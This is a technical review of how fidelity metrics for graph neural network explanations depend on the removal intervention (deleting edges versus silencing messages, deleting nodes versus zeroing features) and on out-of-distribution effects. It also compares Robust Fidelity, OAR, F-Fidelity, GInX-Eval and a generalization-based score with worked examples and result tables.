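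Published methods do both. *CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) deletes edges by setting entries in the adjacency matrix to zero, then recomputes each node's degree from the remaining edges. It never removes a node's connection to itself, so the node always keeps its own information. *RAW-Explainer* (2025), a method for networks that predict missing facts in knowledge graphs, also takes the structural approach. When the network averages messages, the method adjusts the divisor to the number of neighbors that the mask effectively leaves in place.

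PyTorch Geometric silences messages instead of deleting edges. *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.message_passing* multiplies each message by the edge's mask value just before the layer combines the messages. By then a GCN has applied its degree weights and a GAT its attention weights. The library's fidelity function applies its edge masks the same way, so its Fid+ and Fid− for edges measure the effect of silencing, although the documentation describes removing a subgraph. According to *utils.py*, the same mask applies in every layer. Silencing could also target a single layer, whereas a deleted edge is missing from all of them.

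Some methods silence messages on purpose. *Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (2026) masks messages but computes the degree weights on the unmasked graph. According to the paper, this guarantees that a mask of all ones reproduces the original output exactly. Recomputing the degrees from the mask would guarantee the same thing, because a mask of all ones leaves them unchanged, so the guarantee isn't a reason to prefer silencing.

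Setting an edge's weight to zero may not stop information from passing along it. In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) compared "hard" removal, which takes edges out of the graph, with "soft" removal, which sets their weights to zero. In their GIN, which accepts edge weights, each layer adds a transformed version of the weight to the neighbor's features, so the features still get through when the weight is zero. In their GAT, the edge weight determines only part of the attention score, and the part that depends on the nodes remains. After they retrained the models on the altered graphs, hard removal typically lowered accuracy by roughly 0.1 and soft removal by roughly 0.01. Without retraining, the three explainers with the best faithfulness scores differed between hard and soft removal on five of six datasets.

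### Deleting a node or zeroing its features

Deleting a node removes more than the node's own information. Rong and colleagues delete important nodes with all their edges, which also cuts every path through those nodes. When pruning a node splits the graph, the search in SubgraphX keeps only the largest piece, so a single pruning step can discard many nodes.

In nitromethane, deleting the nitrogen leaves a carbon and two oxygens with no bonds. These atoms receive no messages, so each keeps its original vector through both layers. The readout, which sums the vectors, falls from (6, 10, 12) to (1, 0, 2). Most of the drop in the carbon and oxygen entries occurs because the remaining atoms can no longer exchange messages.

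Mean pooling, a readout that averages the node vectors, adds another complication because deleting a node also reduces the number of nodes it divides by. Suppose four nodes end with the values 5, 5, 5 and 1, for an average of 4, and that deleting one wouldn't change the others. Deleting the node with the 1 raises the average to 5, while deleting a node with a 5 lowers it to about 3.67. Deleting a node whose value equals the average of the rest has no effect. If the readout were a sum, deleting a node would change the total by that node's value. A removal test on a network with mean pooling therefore partly measures how a node differs from the average.

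Feature zeroing avoids these structural changes. In SubgraphX, Yuan and colleagues score a subgraph by setting the features of excluded nodes to zero and leaving the nodes in place, because graphs are very sensitive to structural changes. When the model classifies a single node, they never zero that node. The drawback is that a zeroed node still takes part in message passing.

In nitromethane, setting the nitrogen's features to (0, 0, 0) doesn't stop information about the oxygens from reaching the carbon through the nitrogen. After one layer, the nitrogen holds (1, 0, 2), the sum of the vectors of the carbon and the two oxygens. It passes this sum on in the second layer, and the carbon ends with (2, 0, 2). The carbon ends with (2, 2, 2) in the intact molecule, so its oxygen entry is unchanged. The readout is (6, 0, 12), which differs from the original (6, 10, 12) only in the nitrogen entry.

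The zeroed node also reveals its position, because its vector after one layer, (1, 0, 2), shows that an unknown atom sits between one carbon and two oxygens. That fits a nitro group or a carboxyl group and rules out most alternatives. The node still counts toward its neighbors' degrees in a GCN, takes a share of their attention in a GAT and adds to the divisor in mean pooling. If the messages depend on edge features, the model still receives the node's bond types. In *Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking*, Janisiów, Kochańczyk and colleagues (2025) warn that this leakage can make an explanation look better than it is, and they measured the leakage on pairs of molecules.

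Zeroing suits the narrow question of whether the model uses a node's own features, given the node's place in the graph. It is a poor test of what the model would do without the node. DIG, a software library that includes SubgraphX, uses zeroing by default and offers an alternative setting called "split". This setting controls both the search for the explanation and the scores the software reports for it, so the explainer and its test use the same intervention, which the user may never have considered.

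### When deletion and silencing agree

For edges, there is a precise answer to when the choice makes no difference. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, prove that deletion and silencing give identical outputs if every layer meets two conditions:

- Adding a message of zero never changes the combined message. This is true of a sum but not of an average, because each zero increases the divisor.
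- The weight on each remaining message doesn't depend on which other edges exist. This is true of a GIN, where every weight is 1. It isn't true of a GCN, whose weights depend on degrees, or of a GAT, whose weights must sum to 1 at each node.

The proof goes layer by layer. Neither intervention changes the nodes' initial features, so the remaining messages in the first layer are identical. Deletion drops the chosen messages, and silencing replaces them with zeros. If zero messages don't affect the aggregation and the remaining messages keep the same weights, every node ends the layer with the same vector under both interventions. The same argument then applies to each later layer. The readout is also the same because both interventions keep every node.

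A network can break both conditions and still agree if the two failures cancel. For example, a layer could multiply each message by the number of neighbors and then take the average, which gives the sum. Ordinary architectures don't do this. Di Mauro and colleagues tried every possible set of removed edges on a small irregular graph, using untrained networks, and recorded the largest difference in a logit, the score for a class before the model converts scores into probabilities. The difference was 0 for GIN, 0.61 for GCN and 0.72 for GATv2, a revised version of GAT. GraphSAGE, which can either add or average messages, had a difference of 0 with a sum and 0.41 with an average, using the same weights.

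When a layer adds weighted messages, the gap after the first layer has an exact formula. Let $E$ be the set of edges, $U$ the edges to remove, $\psi(x_u, x_v)$ the message from node $u$ to node $v$, and $c_{uv}(\cdot)$ the weight that the layer gives this message for a particular set of edges. The combined message at node $v$ under deletion, minus the combined message under silencing, is

$$\Delta_v = \sum_{(u,v) \in E \setminus U} \left[c_{uv}(E \setminus U) - c_{uv}(E)\right] \psi(x_u, x_v)$$

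The sum covers only the remaining edges because the removed edges contribute nothing under either intervention. The whole gap therefore comes from deletion changing the weights of the remaining edges. The formula applies to an average of three messages, where each has a weight of 1/3 and deleting one edge raises the other two weights to 1/2. For the edge that carried the 6, the gap is (1/2 − 1/3) × (0 + 3) = 0.5, which is the difference between 1.5 and 1 in the first example.

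Removing an edge can change messages on edges some distance away. In a GCN, deleting one of nitromethane's nitrogen–oxygen bonds lowers the nitrogen's degree count from 4 to 3. This raises the weight on the nitrogen's message to the carbon from about 0.35 to 0.41, even though the carbon–nitrogen bond is unchanged.

A tester can't predict the size of the gap from the weights alone, because the messages may cancel. If the weights on messages of 1 and −1 both rise by 2, the gap is zero, while if the weight on a single message of 1 rises by 1, the gap is 1. Later layers can also enlarge or shrink the gap from the first layer, so the tester has to run both interventions to measure the effect on a prediction.

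### Rankings built with one intervention and scored with another

An explainer also alters the model's computation to produce its scores, so the choice of what removal means arises both when building a ranking and when testing it. Di Mauro and colleagues tested whether a ranking scores better when the test uses the same intervention that was used to build it.

The researchers used Integrated Gradients to score edges. Each edge gets a gate whose value rises gradually from 0 to 1, and the method accumulates the gradient of the output with respect to the gate. In the structural version, the gate acts before the network computes its degree weights or attention. In the message version, it multiplies the finished message. Each version produces its own ranking of a graph's edges, and the researchers scored each ranking by deletion and by silencing.

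The score is the area under the curve of the drop in output as the top-ranked edges disappear, from none to half of them in steps of 10%. A larger area is better here, unlike the area under the output itself. Write $F_{SM}$ for the area of a ranking built structurally ($S$) and scored by silencing messages ($M$), and likewise for the other three combinations. The comparisons are

$$C_S = F_{SS} - F_{MS}, \qquad C_M = F_{MM} - F_{SM}, \qquad D = C_S + C_M$$

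$C_S$ is the structural ranking's lead over the message ranking when the test deletes edges, and $C_M$ is the message ranking's lead over the structural ranking when the test silences them. Their sum $D$ is the interaction, which is positive if the structural ranking's lead is larger under deletion than under silencing. $D$ can be positive even when one ranking does better in both tests. For example, if $C_S$ is 2 and $C_M$ is −1, then $D$ is 1, but the structural ranking does better in both. Di Mauro and colleagues therefore use the term "matched superiority" only when $C_S$ and $C_M$ are both positive.

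The study used nine graph-classification datasets, four of them artificial and five real, mostly of molecules. For each combination of dataset and architecture, the researchers trained 40 networks, using ten random seeds at each depth from two to five layers. They explained up to 50 test graphs with each network. Nine of the 22 combinations used GIN and served as controls, because the theory predicts no difference between the two interventions for that architecture. The largest gap in any control was below 0.00001 on the logit, which is rounding error.

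Di Mauro and colleagues left the combinations that used Tox21, a toxicity dataset, out of the main analysis because the models had learned almost nothing on it. These combinations involved three networks. Eight combinations with GCN and three with GATv2 remained. The interaction was positive in 10 of these 11 combinations, and nine showed matched superiority. The table shows five of the 11, including the two without matched superiority.

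| Dataset and network | $C_S$ | $C_M$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.49 | 1.63 | 3.12 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.89 | 0.22 | 1.11 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.11 | 1.24 | 1.13 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.55 | 0.29 | −0.26 |

These differences are large enough to matter. The curve covers half of the edges, so an area of 0.5 corresponds to an average drop of 1 in the logit. On Mutagenicity, the structural ranking lowered the GCN's logit by about 1.8 more than the message ranking did when the test deleted edges, but lowered it less when the test silenced them.

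On Synth-Dist, an artificial task about how far apart two patterns are, the message ranking had the larger area under both tests. On BA-2Motifs, the 95% interval for $D$ ran from −0.56 to 0.06, so the direction was unclear. $D$ also differed by depth, at 0.43 with two layers and −0.92 with four, which the average does not show. All three GATv2 cases involve molecules, so the evidence for attention networks is more limited than the count of 11 suggests.

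The results were weaker for GNNExplainer. Di Mauro and colleagues compared PyTorch Geometric's version, which silences messages, with a structural version. Each version did better under its own intervention in only four of the 11 cases, and on BA-MultiShapes each did better under the other's. The researchers also scored the rankings from PyTorch Geometric's version under both silencing and deletion. The area on the logit clearly differed in seven cases, and was larger under silencing in five and under deletion in two.

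Much of this inconsistency may come from GNNExplainer itself. Rerunning it on the same graph often produced a very different ranking. The experiment trained it for 100 steps, but in a pilot the rankings had not settled even after 1,600. Di Mauro and colleagues treat this part as exploratory. It shows that the same ranking can get a different score when only the test's intervention changes, but not that an explainer generally scores best when the test uses the explainer's own intervention.

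### Which output to read

The target class's logit was the main output in this study, but a tester could also read its margin or its probability. With two classes, the margin is the target's logit minus the other class's logit. With more classes, it compares the target's logit with the combined strength of all the others:

$$\text{margin} = z_c - \log \sum_{k \neq c} e^{z_k}$$

Suppose removing an edge lowers the target class's logit from 4 to 3 and the other class's from 1 to −1. Judged by the target's logit, the edge supported the prediction. But the margin between the two logits rises from 3 to 4 and the target's probability from 0.95 to 0.98, so the model is more confident without the edge.

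The probability depends only on the margin, so for any one removal the two move in the same direction. Their average changes can still have opposite signs, because the same change in margin has a large effect on a probability near 0.5 and almost none on a probability near 1. On BA-2Motifs, for example, the interaction was −0.54 on the margin, though not clearly different from zero, and a clearly positive 0.04 on the probability. SPMotif, another artificial dataset, had a clear interaction on the logit but not on the margin or the probability. The interaction was positive in 10 of the 11 cases on the logit, nine on the margin and 10 on the probability, though the 10 cases on the logit were not the same as the 10 on the probability. There was matched superiority in nine cases on the logit, eight on the margin and nine on the probability.

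For a claim about the model's prediction, the margin or the probability is better than the logit, because a logit can change without affecting how the class compares with the other classes. Using the probability matches the usual definition of Fid+, while the margin still shows changes when the model is almost certain.

### One direction or both

A GNN usually stores an undirected edge as two directed ones, so that each node can send messages to the other. An explainer can score the two directions separately, and a test that removes edges by score may remove only one of them. In nitromethane, for example, the carbon could stop receiving messages from the nitrogen but still send messages to it. This is a meaningful change to the network's computation, but it doesn't correspond to removing the chemical bond.

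The unit also changes what a budget means. A molecule with 20 bonds has 40 directed edges. A 10% budget removes two complete bonds if the unit is a bond, or four directed edges, which may come from four different bonds, if the unit is a directed edge.

Di Mauro and colleagues ranked directed edges in their main analysis, then repeated it with whole bonds, scoring each bond as the sum of its two directed edges' scores. With Integrated Gradients, this sum keeps the total equal to the change in output that the method explains. On the logit, all 11 cases had both a positive interaction and matched superiority when whole bonds were ranked. BA-2Motifs, the exception in the directed-edge analysis, moved from −0.26 to 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.49. By contrast, breaking ties between equally ranked edges in 20 random orders changed none of the main verdicts.

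If the edges represent symmetric relationships, such as bonds or friendships, removing both directions is the natural choice. Lucic and colleagues do this for undirected graphs by using one mask value for both directions. Removing a single direction makes sense when the graph is directed, as with citations, or when the question is about how messages flow inside the network.

### Why seeds are the replicates

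With 40 networks and up to 50 graphs each, one combination of dataset and architecture could yield 2,000 values of $D$, but these values aren't independent. Each network applies the same weights to all its graphs, so a quirk of its training can shift all their results in the same direction. Testing more graphs measures the effect of that quirk more precisely but doesn't show whether another training run would have it.

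Di Mauro and colleagues therefore averaged over the graphs for each network, then over the four depths for each seed. This left ten values, one per seed. Each seed determined both the random choices in training and the division of the data. They computed intervals by resampling these ten values, and tested significance by calculating how often a result at least as extreme would occur if each value's sign were random. Ten values have 1,024 possible patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. All ten positive interactions on the logit had this p-value, which rose to 0.005 after a correction for multiple tests.

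The right sample depends on the claim. A developer who wants to know whether an explanation method works on one finished model can treat the test graphs as the sample, because the model won't be retrained. A claim about GCNs in general, or about how an explainer usually behaves on a dataset, requires several independently trained models. Even ten seeds give only approximate intervals, and 11 chosen cases can't show how common the effect is elsewhere.

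### Choosing an intervention

Deletion and silencing answer different questions, so Di Mauro and colleagues don't recommend deletion over silencing. To find out what the model would predict if two people in a social network weren't connected, a tester should delete the edge and let the degrees and attention adjust. To find out whether the model uses the information arriving over that connection, the tester should silence the message. Similarly, deleting a node tests what the model would predict without it, while zeroing its features tests whether the model uses those features when the node stays in place.

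When the question doesn't determine whether to use deletion or silencing, as when a developer only wants to compare two explainers, it is best to score each ranking both ways and report both results. If one explainer wins under deletion and the other under silencing, there is no overall winner. A comparison that uses only one intervention may favor whichever explainer was built with it. For a GIN that sums its messages, deleting an edge and silencing it should give the same result, so one test of edge removal is enough. Running both is still a useful check on the code, because any difference beyond rounding error means that one of the interventions has a bug.

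To interpret a fidelity score, readers need to know the intervention, the output, the target class and whether the test removed one or both directions of an edge. Software defaults often determine these details, so a tester may have to read the source code to find out what "removed" meant.

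## When removal creates graphs the model was not trained on

Suppose a tester deletes a molecule's nitro group and the predicted probability of "mutagenic" falls from 0.92 to 0.35, giving a Fid+ of 0.57. The probability may have fallen because the model relied on the nitro group. It may also have fallen because the deletion left a broken molecule unlike anything in the training data, for which the model's output is close to arbitrary. Fid+ cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

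Training makes a model accurate on graphs that resemble its training data, but puts little constraint on its output for out-of-distribution graphs. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* that Fid+ and Fid− rest on the false assumption that the model stays accurate on the altered graphs. In a simplified version of one of their examples, every graph has 100 nodes and about 500 random edges, and half the graphs also contain one particular cycle through all 100 nodes. The model predicts class 1 if a graph contains the cycle and has at least 250 edges. Almost every graph has that many edges, so the cycle alone decides the prediction and is a perfect explanation. But the cycle has only 100 edges, so if the tester keeps it and removes everything else, the model predicts class 0. For the graphs that contain the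 cycle, the accuracy version of Fid− is therefore 1, the worst possible score. This score correctly describes what the model does with a bare cycle, but a tester usually wants to know which parts of a normal graph the model uses.

The error can also make a bad explanation look good. *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a molecule that is mutagenic because of an amino group (NH₂). When the GNN receives only a harmless carbon–chlorine fragment of the molecule, it still predicts "mutagenic", so the fragment looks like a sufficient explanation.

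*GInX-Eval* found that a GIN trained on MUTAG classified explanation subgraphs from toxic molecules as non-toxic. The model's graph-level vectors for these subgraphs were also closer to those of non-toxic molecules. A correct explanation of a toxic molecule would therefore get a poor Fid−. If the model classifies small fragments in general as non-toxic, almost any fragment of a non-toxic molecule would get a good Fid−.

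### Why graphs break easily

Fang and colleagues argue that graphs are more vulnerable to this problem than images because an edge either exists or doesn't, so deleting one can violate a rule that every training graph obeys. In molecules, for example, valency rules determine how many bonds each kind of atom forms, and deleting one bond can leave two atoms with too few. In other graphs, removal can produce an unusual size or degree distribution.

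Removal can also split a graph into pieces that can't exchange messages, as when deleting the nitrogen from nitromethane left three isolated atoms. Keeping only the edges in an explanation also leaves disconnected pieces if those edges are scattered. An explainer that returns connected subgraphs may score better simply because the model can process them more easily.

Removal can cause this problem with images too. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) masked a random 10% of an image classifier's input, and its accuracy fell from 73% to 42%. The same masking lowered a text classifier's accuracy only from 82% to 80%. The size of the problem depends on the model as well as the type of data, so a tester has to measure it.

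### Robust Fidelity: removing a random portion

Robust Fidelity keeps the model unchanged and removes less of the graph. Let $E_\alpha(H)$ be a random selection of edges from $H$ that includes each edge independently with probability $\alpha$. With $S$ for the explanation subgraph and $y$ for the target class, the two scores are

$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = \mathbb{E}\left[f(G)_y - f\big(G \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(S)\big)_y\right]$$

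$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-} = \mathbb{E}\left[f(G)_y - f\big(S \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus S)\big)_y\right]$$

Here $\alpha_1$ is the expected share of explanation edges that the tester removes, and $\alpha_2$ is the expected share of complement edges that the tester keeps. Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives the ordinary scores. Setting $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$ leaves the graph intact, so both scores are zero for every explanation. Zheng and colleagues used $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$. For each graph, they drew 50 random selections, ran the model on each altered graph and averaged the changes in output. They used the true label as $y$, not the predicted class.

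To test the scores, they started from the pattern that determines each graph's label, such as a house or a cycle. They made explanations ranging from perfect to nearly useless by removing up to 90% of the pattern's edges and adding up to 90% of the other edges. A good score should get worse as an explanation moves away from the true pattern. The table shows the rank correlation between Fid+ and that distance; the ideal correlation is −1.

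| Dataset | GCN, ordinary | GCN, robust | GIN, ordinary | GIN, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The robust score ranked the explanations almost perfectly in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, a GIN on Tree-Grid, both scores ranked them exactly backwards. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN generalizes poorly on this task, but its test accuracy there was 97%, so the failure remains unexplained.

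They also took one graph from each of two datasets and compared its true explanation with an adversarial one, which they chose to contain no information about the label. A higher Fid+ and a lower Fid− indicate a better explanation.

| Explanation | Ordinary Fid+ | Ordinary Fid− | Robust Fid+ | Robust Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs, true | −0.012 | −0.036 | 0.169 | 0.002 |
| BA-2Motifs, adversarial | −0.010 | −0.052 | 0.009 | 0.103 |
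| MUTAG, true | 0.619 | 0.627 | 0.092 | 0.303 |
| MUTAG, adversarial | 0.697 | −0.030 | 0.056 | 0.352 |

In both cases, the adversarial explanation scores better than the true one on both ordinary measures and worse on both robust ones. The BA-2Motifs case is weak evidence against ordinary fidelity, because the two explanations' ordinary scores differ by less than 0.02 and negative Fid− values aren't better than zero. The MUTAG case is more striking because the true explanation on its own lowered the probability of the correct class by 0.627, while the adversarial one left it almost unchanged.

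These comparisons assume that the models use the pattern that determines the label. That is plausible for the artificial datasets, on which the models were at least 94% accurate. On MUTAG they were only 81% to 82% accurate, so they may have relied partly on something else. If so, the "adversarial" fragment could be closer than the nitro group to what the models use.

The mathematical argument for Robust Fidelity also assumes that a model becomes less reliable gradually as a graph differs from typical ones by more edges. Removing one or two edges would then reduce its reliability only slightly. But if a single deletion can break a valency rule, as Fang and colleagues argue, even removing so few edges may produce a graph unlike those the model was trained on.

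Removing each edge with only a low probability also weakens the signal. If an explanation has ten edges and each is removed with probability 0.1, about 35% of samples keep all ten ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$) and show no change in output. If losing any of the edges would lower the output by 0.5, the average drop would be only about 0.33. A nitro group in MUTAG has two edges, so 81% of samples would keep both, and the same 0.5 effect would give an average drop of about 0.10. Robust scores are therefore easiest to compare between explanations of the same size.

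A tester could instead remove a fixed number of edges each time. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng et al.) describes the robust Fid+ this way and rounds the number down. With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, an explanation of fewer than ten edges would lose no edges, so the tester should remove at least one.

Even when an edge is removed, the model's output may hardly change. Removing one edge is enough to change it if the model needs the whole pattern, but not if the model can recognize the pattern from what remains. A low robust Fid+ is therefore weaker evidence against an explanation than a high one is for it.

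### OAR: changing the rest of the graph

Fang and colleagues keep the explanation fixed and change the rest of the graph. Their method draws on adversarial robustness, which measures how much an attacker must change an input to flip the model's prediction. If the explanation contains the evidence the model uses, changes elsewhere should have little effect on the prediction.

Fang and colleagues first defined the score as the smallest number of edge changes outside the explanation that would flip the prediction. That number is hard to find, and for a very good explanation it may not exist. Their practical score, called OOD-resistant adversarial robustness (OAR), measures the average change in output instead:

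1. Train a variational graph autoencoder on the dataset. This is a network that compresses each node into a short vector and then reconstructs the edges from the vectors.
2. Keep the explanation fixed and randomly add or delete edges in the rest of the graph. Repeat this to get many altered graphs.
3. Run the GNN on each altered graph, and weight its output by the inverse of the autoencoder's reconstruction error.
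4. Compare the weighted average with the original output. The closer they are, the better the explanation.

The weights reduce the influence of strange graphs, which the autoencoder reconstructs badly. Suppose two altered graphs have reconstruction errors of 1 and 4, and the GNN gives the target class a probability of 0.9 for the first and 0.3 for the second. The weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so the weighted average is 0.78, compared with an unweighted average of 0.60. In Fang and colleagues' examples, molecules with broken carbon rings got low weights.

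SimOAR, a simplified version, omits the autoencoder and changes only a small share of the graph's edges, which makes it much like the robust version of Fid−. Fang and colleagues recommend SimOAR over ordinary removal for most purposes, partly because its rules are easier to inspect than a second neural network.

They used each method to rank six explainers and compared each ranking with one based on recall, the share of the known correct edges that an explainer found. They call their measure of agreement a Kendall correlation, but the reported values match the share of explainer pairs that both rankings put in the same order, for which the chance level is 0.5 rather than zero.

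| Dataset | Ordinary removal | SimOAR | OAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA3, artificial graphs | 0.73 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| TR3, artificial graphs | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| MNIST-sp, handwritten digits as graphs | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.73 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

On the digit graphs, the ranking by ordinary removal was worse than chance. Six explainers make only 15 pairs, so a difference of 0.07 is a single pair. As with Robust Fidelity, the comparison assumes that the model relies on the parts that people consider correct.

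OAR never changes the explanation, so if a model's output barely depends on a graph's edges, every explanation gets a good score, including a random one. OAR tests a form of sufficiency, so it needs a random control and a separate test of necessity. It also depends on what counts as a normal graph for the autoencoder, which may differ from what counts as normal for the GNN. The autoencoder's error measures only how well it reconstructs edges, so a graph with ordinary connections but an impossible combination of atoms could get a high weight.

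The extra computation is modest for a single graph. On Mutagenicity, ordinary removal took 0.13 milliseconds per graph, SimOAR took 0.96 and OAR took 1.78. Training the autoencoder can take much longer. It accounted for 94% of OAR's total running time on the 70,000 digit graphs.

### F-Fidelity: preparing the model for missing parts

Another approach is to train the model on incomplete inputs. F-Fidelity fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with a random share of their parts masked, up to a maximum of $\beta$, usually 10%. The test then removes random portions of the explanation or the complement, as Robust Fidelity does, but never more than the maximum share masked during fine-tuning.

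Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity on images, time series and text. Applied to the edges of a graph, the rule would work as follows. If the graph has $n$ edges and the explanation has $s$, the shares to remove from the explanation and from the complement are

$$\alpha^+ = \min\left(\alpha_{\text{orig}}, \frac{\beta n}{s}\right), \qquad \alpha^- = \min\left(\alpha_{\text{orig}}, \frac{\beta n}{n - s}\right)$$

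With the default $\alpha_{\text{orig}} = 0.5$, an explanation of 10 edges in a graph of 40 would lose four edges, because 10% of the graph's edges is fewer than half of the explanation's edges. The complement would also lose four of its 30 edges. $\alpha^-$ is the share of the complement that the tester removes, whereas $\alpha_2$ in Robust Fidelity is the share kept.

Fine-tuning worked well for the image classifier. With a random 10% of the input missing, the fine-tuned copy was still 73% accurate. It worked less well for a model that detects faults in boilers, where the copy's accuracy still fell from 86% to 64%.

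To find out whether this improves the test, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to explanations from Grad-CAM. Fid+ should fall as the noise increases, so the ideal correlation between the two is −1. On the image classifier, the correlation was 0.81 for ordinary fidelity, 0.20 for Robust Fidelity and −0.60 for F-Fidelity, which came closest but was still far from ideal. With explanations from a different method, both Robust Fidelity and F-Fidelity reached −1.00.

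The main objection is that the explainer describes one network, while the tester measures the effect of removal on another. Zheng and colleagues found that a higher $\beta$ made the copy more robust but reduced its agreement with the original, so they recommend a moderate value. They also found that Grad-CAM highlighted similar regions in both models, but based this on a visual comparison of examples. Agreement on predictions doesn't show that the two networks rely on the same features, because one could rely on the nitro group and the other on a ring that usually accompanies it.

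Training with random masking may also not prepare a model well for the removal of an explanation, because random deletions are spread across the whole graph, while an explanation is often one connected piece. *RAW-Explainer* raises a similar concern about knowledge graphs, where explanations are concentrated around particular entities, so deleting edges uniformly may expose the model to irrelevant kinds of damage.

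A developer can avoid testing a substitute by including masked inputs in training before the model goes into use. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa this way. Performance didn't fall on any of their 16 datasets, and a statistical test confirmed that masked inputs were no longer out of distribution. If users receive the fine-tuned model, the tester measures the same network that makes the predictions. The same could be done with a GNN, but this doesn't help someone who has to explain a model already in use.

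### ROAR and GInX-Eval: retraining without the top-ranked edges

The most thorough way to avoid testing a model on graphs unlike its training data is to train a model on the altered graphs. Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced this approach for images as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". ROAR removes from every image the pixels that an explainer ranks highest, trains a new model on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls, the missing pixels contained information that the new model couldn't get from the remaining ones.

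GInX-Eval applies the idea to graphs, but fine-tunes the existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. For each share $t$, from 10% upwards, Amara and colleagues removed the top-ranked edges from every training and test graph, fine-tuned the GNN on the new training graphs and tested it on the new test graphs. The score is the resulting error rate:

$$\text{GInX}(t) = 1 - \text{test accuracy}(t)$$

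A higher score means that the removed edges were more informative. A second score, EdgeRank, gives more weight to losses that occur early:

$$\text{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t = 0, 0.1, \ldots, 0.8} (1 - t)\left[\text{GInX}(t + 0.1) - \text{GInX}(t)\right]$$

EdgeRank is 0.30 if accuracy falls by 0.3 in the first step and then stays constant, but only 0.06 if the same fall comes in the last step.

The clearest result comes from BA-HouseGrid, a set of artificial graphs that contain either house or grid patterns. Amara and colleagues compared removing the pattern's edges first, removing them last, and removing edges at random. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell in all three cases, even when only irrelevant edges were missing. With fine-tuning, removing irrelevant edges had no effect, while removing the pattern's edges lowered accuracy sharply after the first 10%. Much of the accuracy loss without fine-tuning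 therefore came from testing the model on graphs unlike those it was trained on.

Across all six datasets, Amara and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, PGExplainer and two other explainers were no better than random, while GNNExplainer did better. These results contradict other comparisons, including the benchmark by Nerini and colleagues, in which gradient methods performed best. However, on all but one of the datasets with annotated explanations, random removal lowered accuracy about as much as removing the annotated explanation, so an explainer's failure to beat random removal on those datasets is little evidence that the explainer is poor.

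Another limitation of retraining is that it tests what information the data contain, not what the original model used. Suppose a GNN relies entirely on the nitro group, but most mutagenic molecules in the data also have a distinctive ring. When every nitro group is removed, the retrained model can learn to use the ring instead, and its accuracy hardly changes. GInX-Eval then gives the nitro group a low score, even though the original model relied on nothing else. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that when edges are correlated, their importance may not show until all of them are removed.

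Retraining can also leak information, because the pattern of missing parts can itself reveal the class. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng et al.) describes this objection to ROAR. If an explainer always cuts a group from the end of mutagenic molecules and breaks a ring in the others, the retrained model can recognize the class from the type of damage. The accuracy then stays high, and the explainer looks worse than it is.

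Another drawback is computing time. Each explainer has to explain the whole training set, and GInX-Eval fine-tunes the model again for every share of edges removed. Even with a single round per explainer, comparing two explainers on 100,000 images took about 7,400 seconds with ROAR and 4,000 with F-Fidelity, which fine-tunes only once. Amara and colleagues present GInX-Eval as a way to check other metrics and annotated explanations, not as a routine test.

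### Scoring explanations by generalization

A 2026 proposal uses unfamiliar graphs on purpose. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, reason that the true cause of a label should keep predicting it when the rest of the data changes. They train a new GNN to concentrate on the nodes that an explainer selects, then test it on graphs that differ from the training graphs. The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) is the percentage improvement over a GNN with no such guidance:

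$$\text{EGS} = \frac{\text{Perf}_{\text{guided}} - \text{Perf}_{\text{base}}}{\text{Perf}_{\text{base}}} \times 100\%$$

Both performances are balanced accuracies on the unfamiliar graphs. To guide the new model, training adds a penalty for each node outside the explanation. The penalty is the squared gradient of the outputs with respect to that node, so the model learns to ignore these nodes.

The experiments used two artificial datasets and two sets of molecules. Zhang and colleagues divided each dataset into quarters by a property such as molecular weight, trained on one quarter and tested on the other three. With four architectures, eight explainers and repeated runs, this required 11,200 models. They report a positive EGS for a GAT with the known correct explanations in all 32 combinations of dataset, property and quarter in their main table, ranging from 0.01% to 10.58%.

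That consistency is less impressive because each reported score is the highest of three results. If guidance had no effect and the three results varied independently around zero, the highest would still be positive seven times out of eight, so about 28 of the 32 scores would be positive by chance. The average of the three would be a fairer summary.

A score of zero can also be misleading. The method reduces each explainer's output to one representative subgraph and looks for it in every graph with a positive label. On artificial graphs of triangles, this subgraph was often a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere. All the nodes then counted as important, so the penalty applied to none of them and the guided model was the same as the ordinary one.

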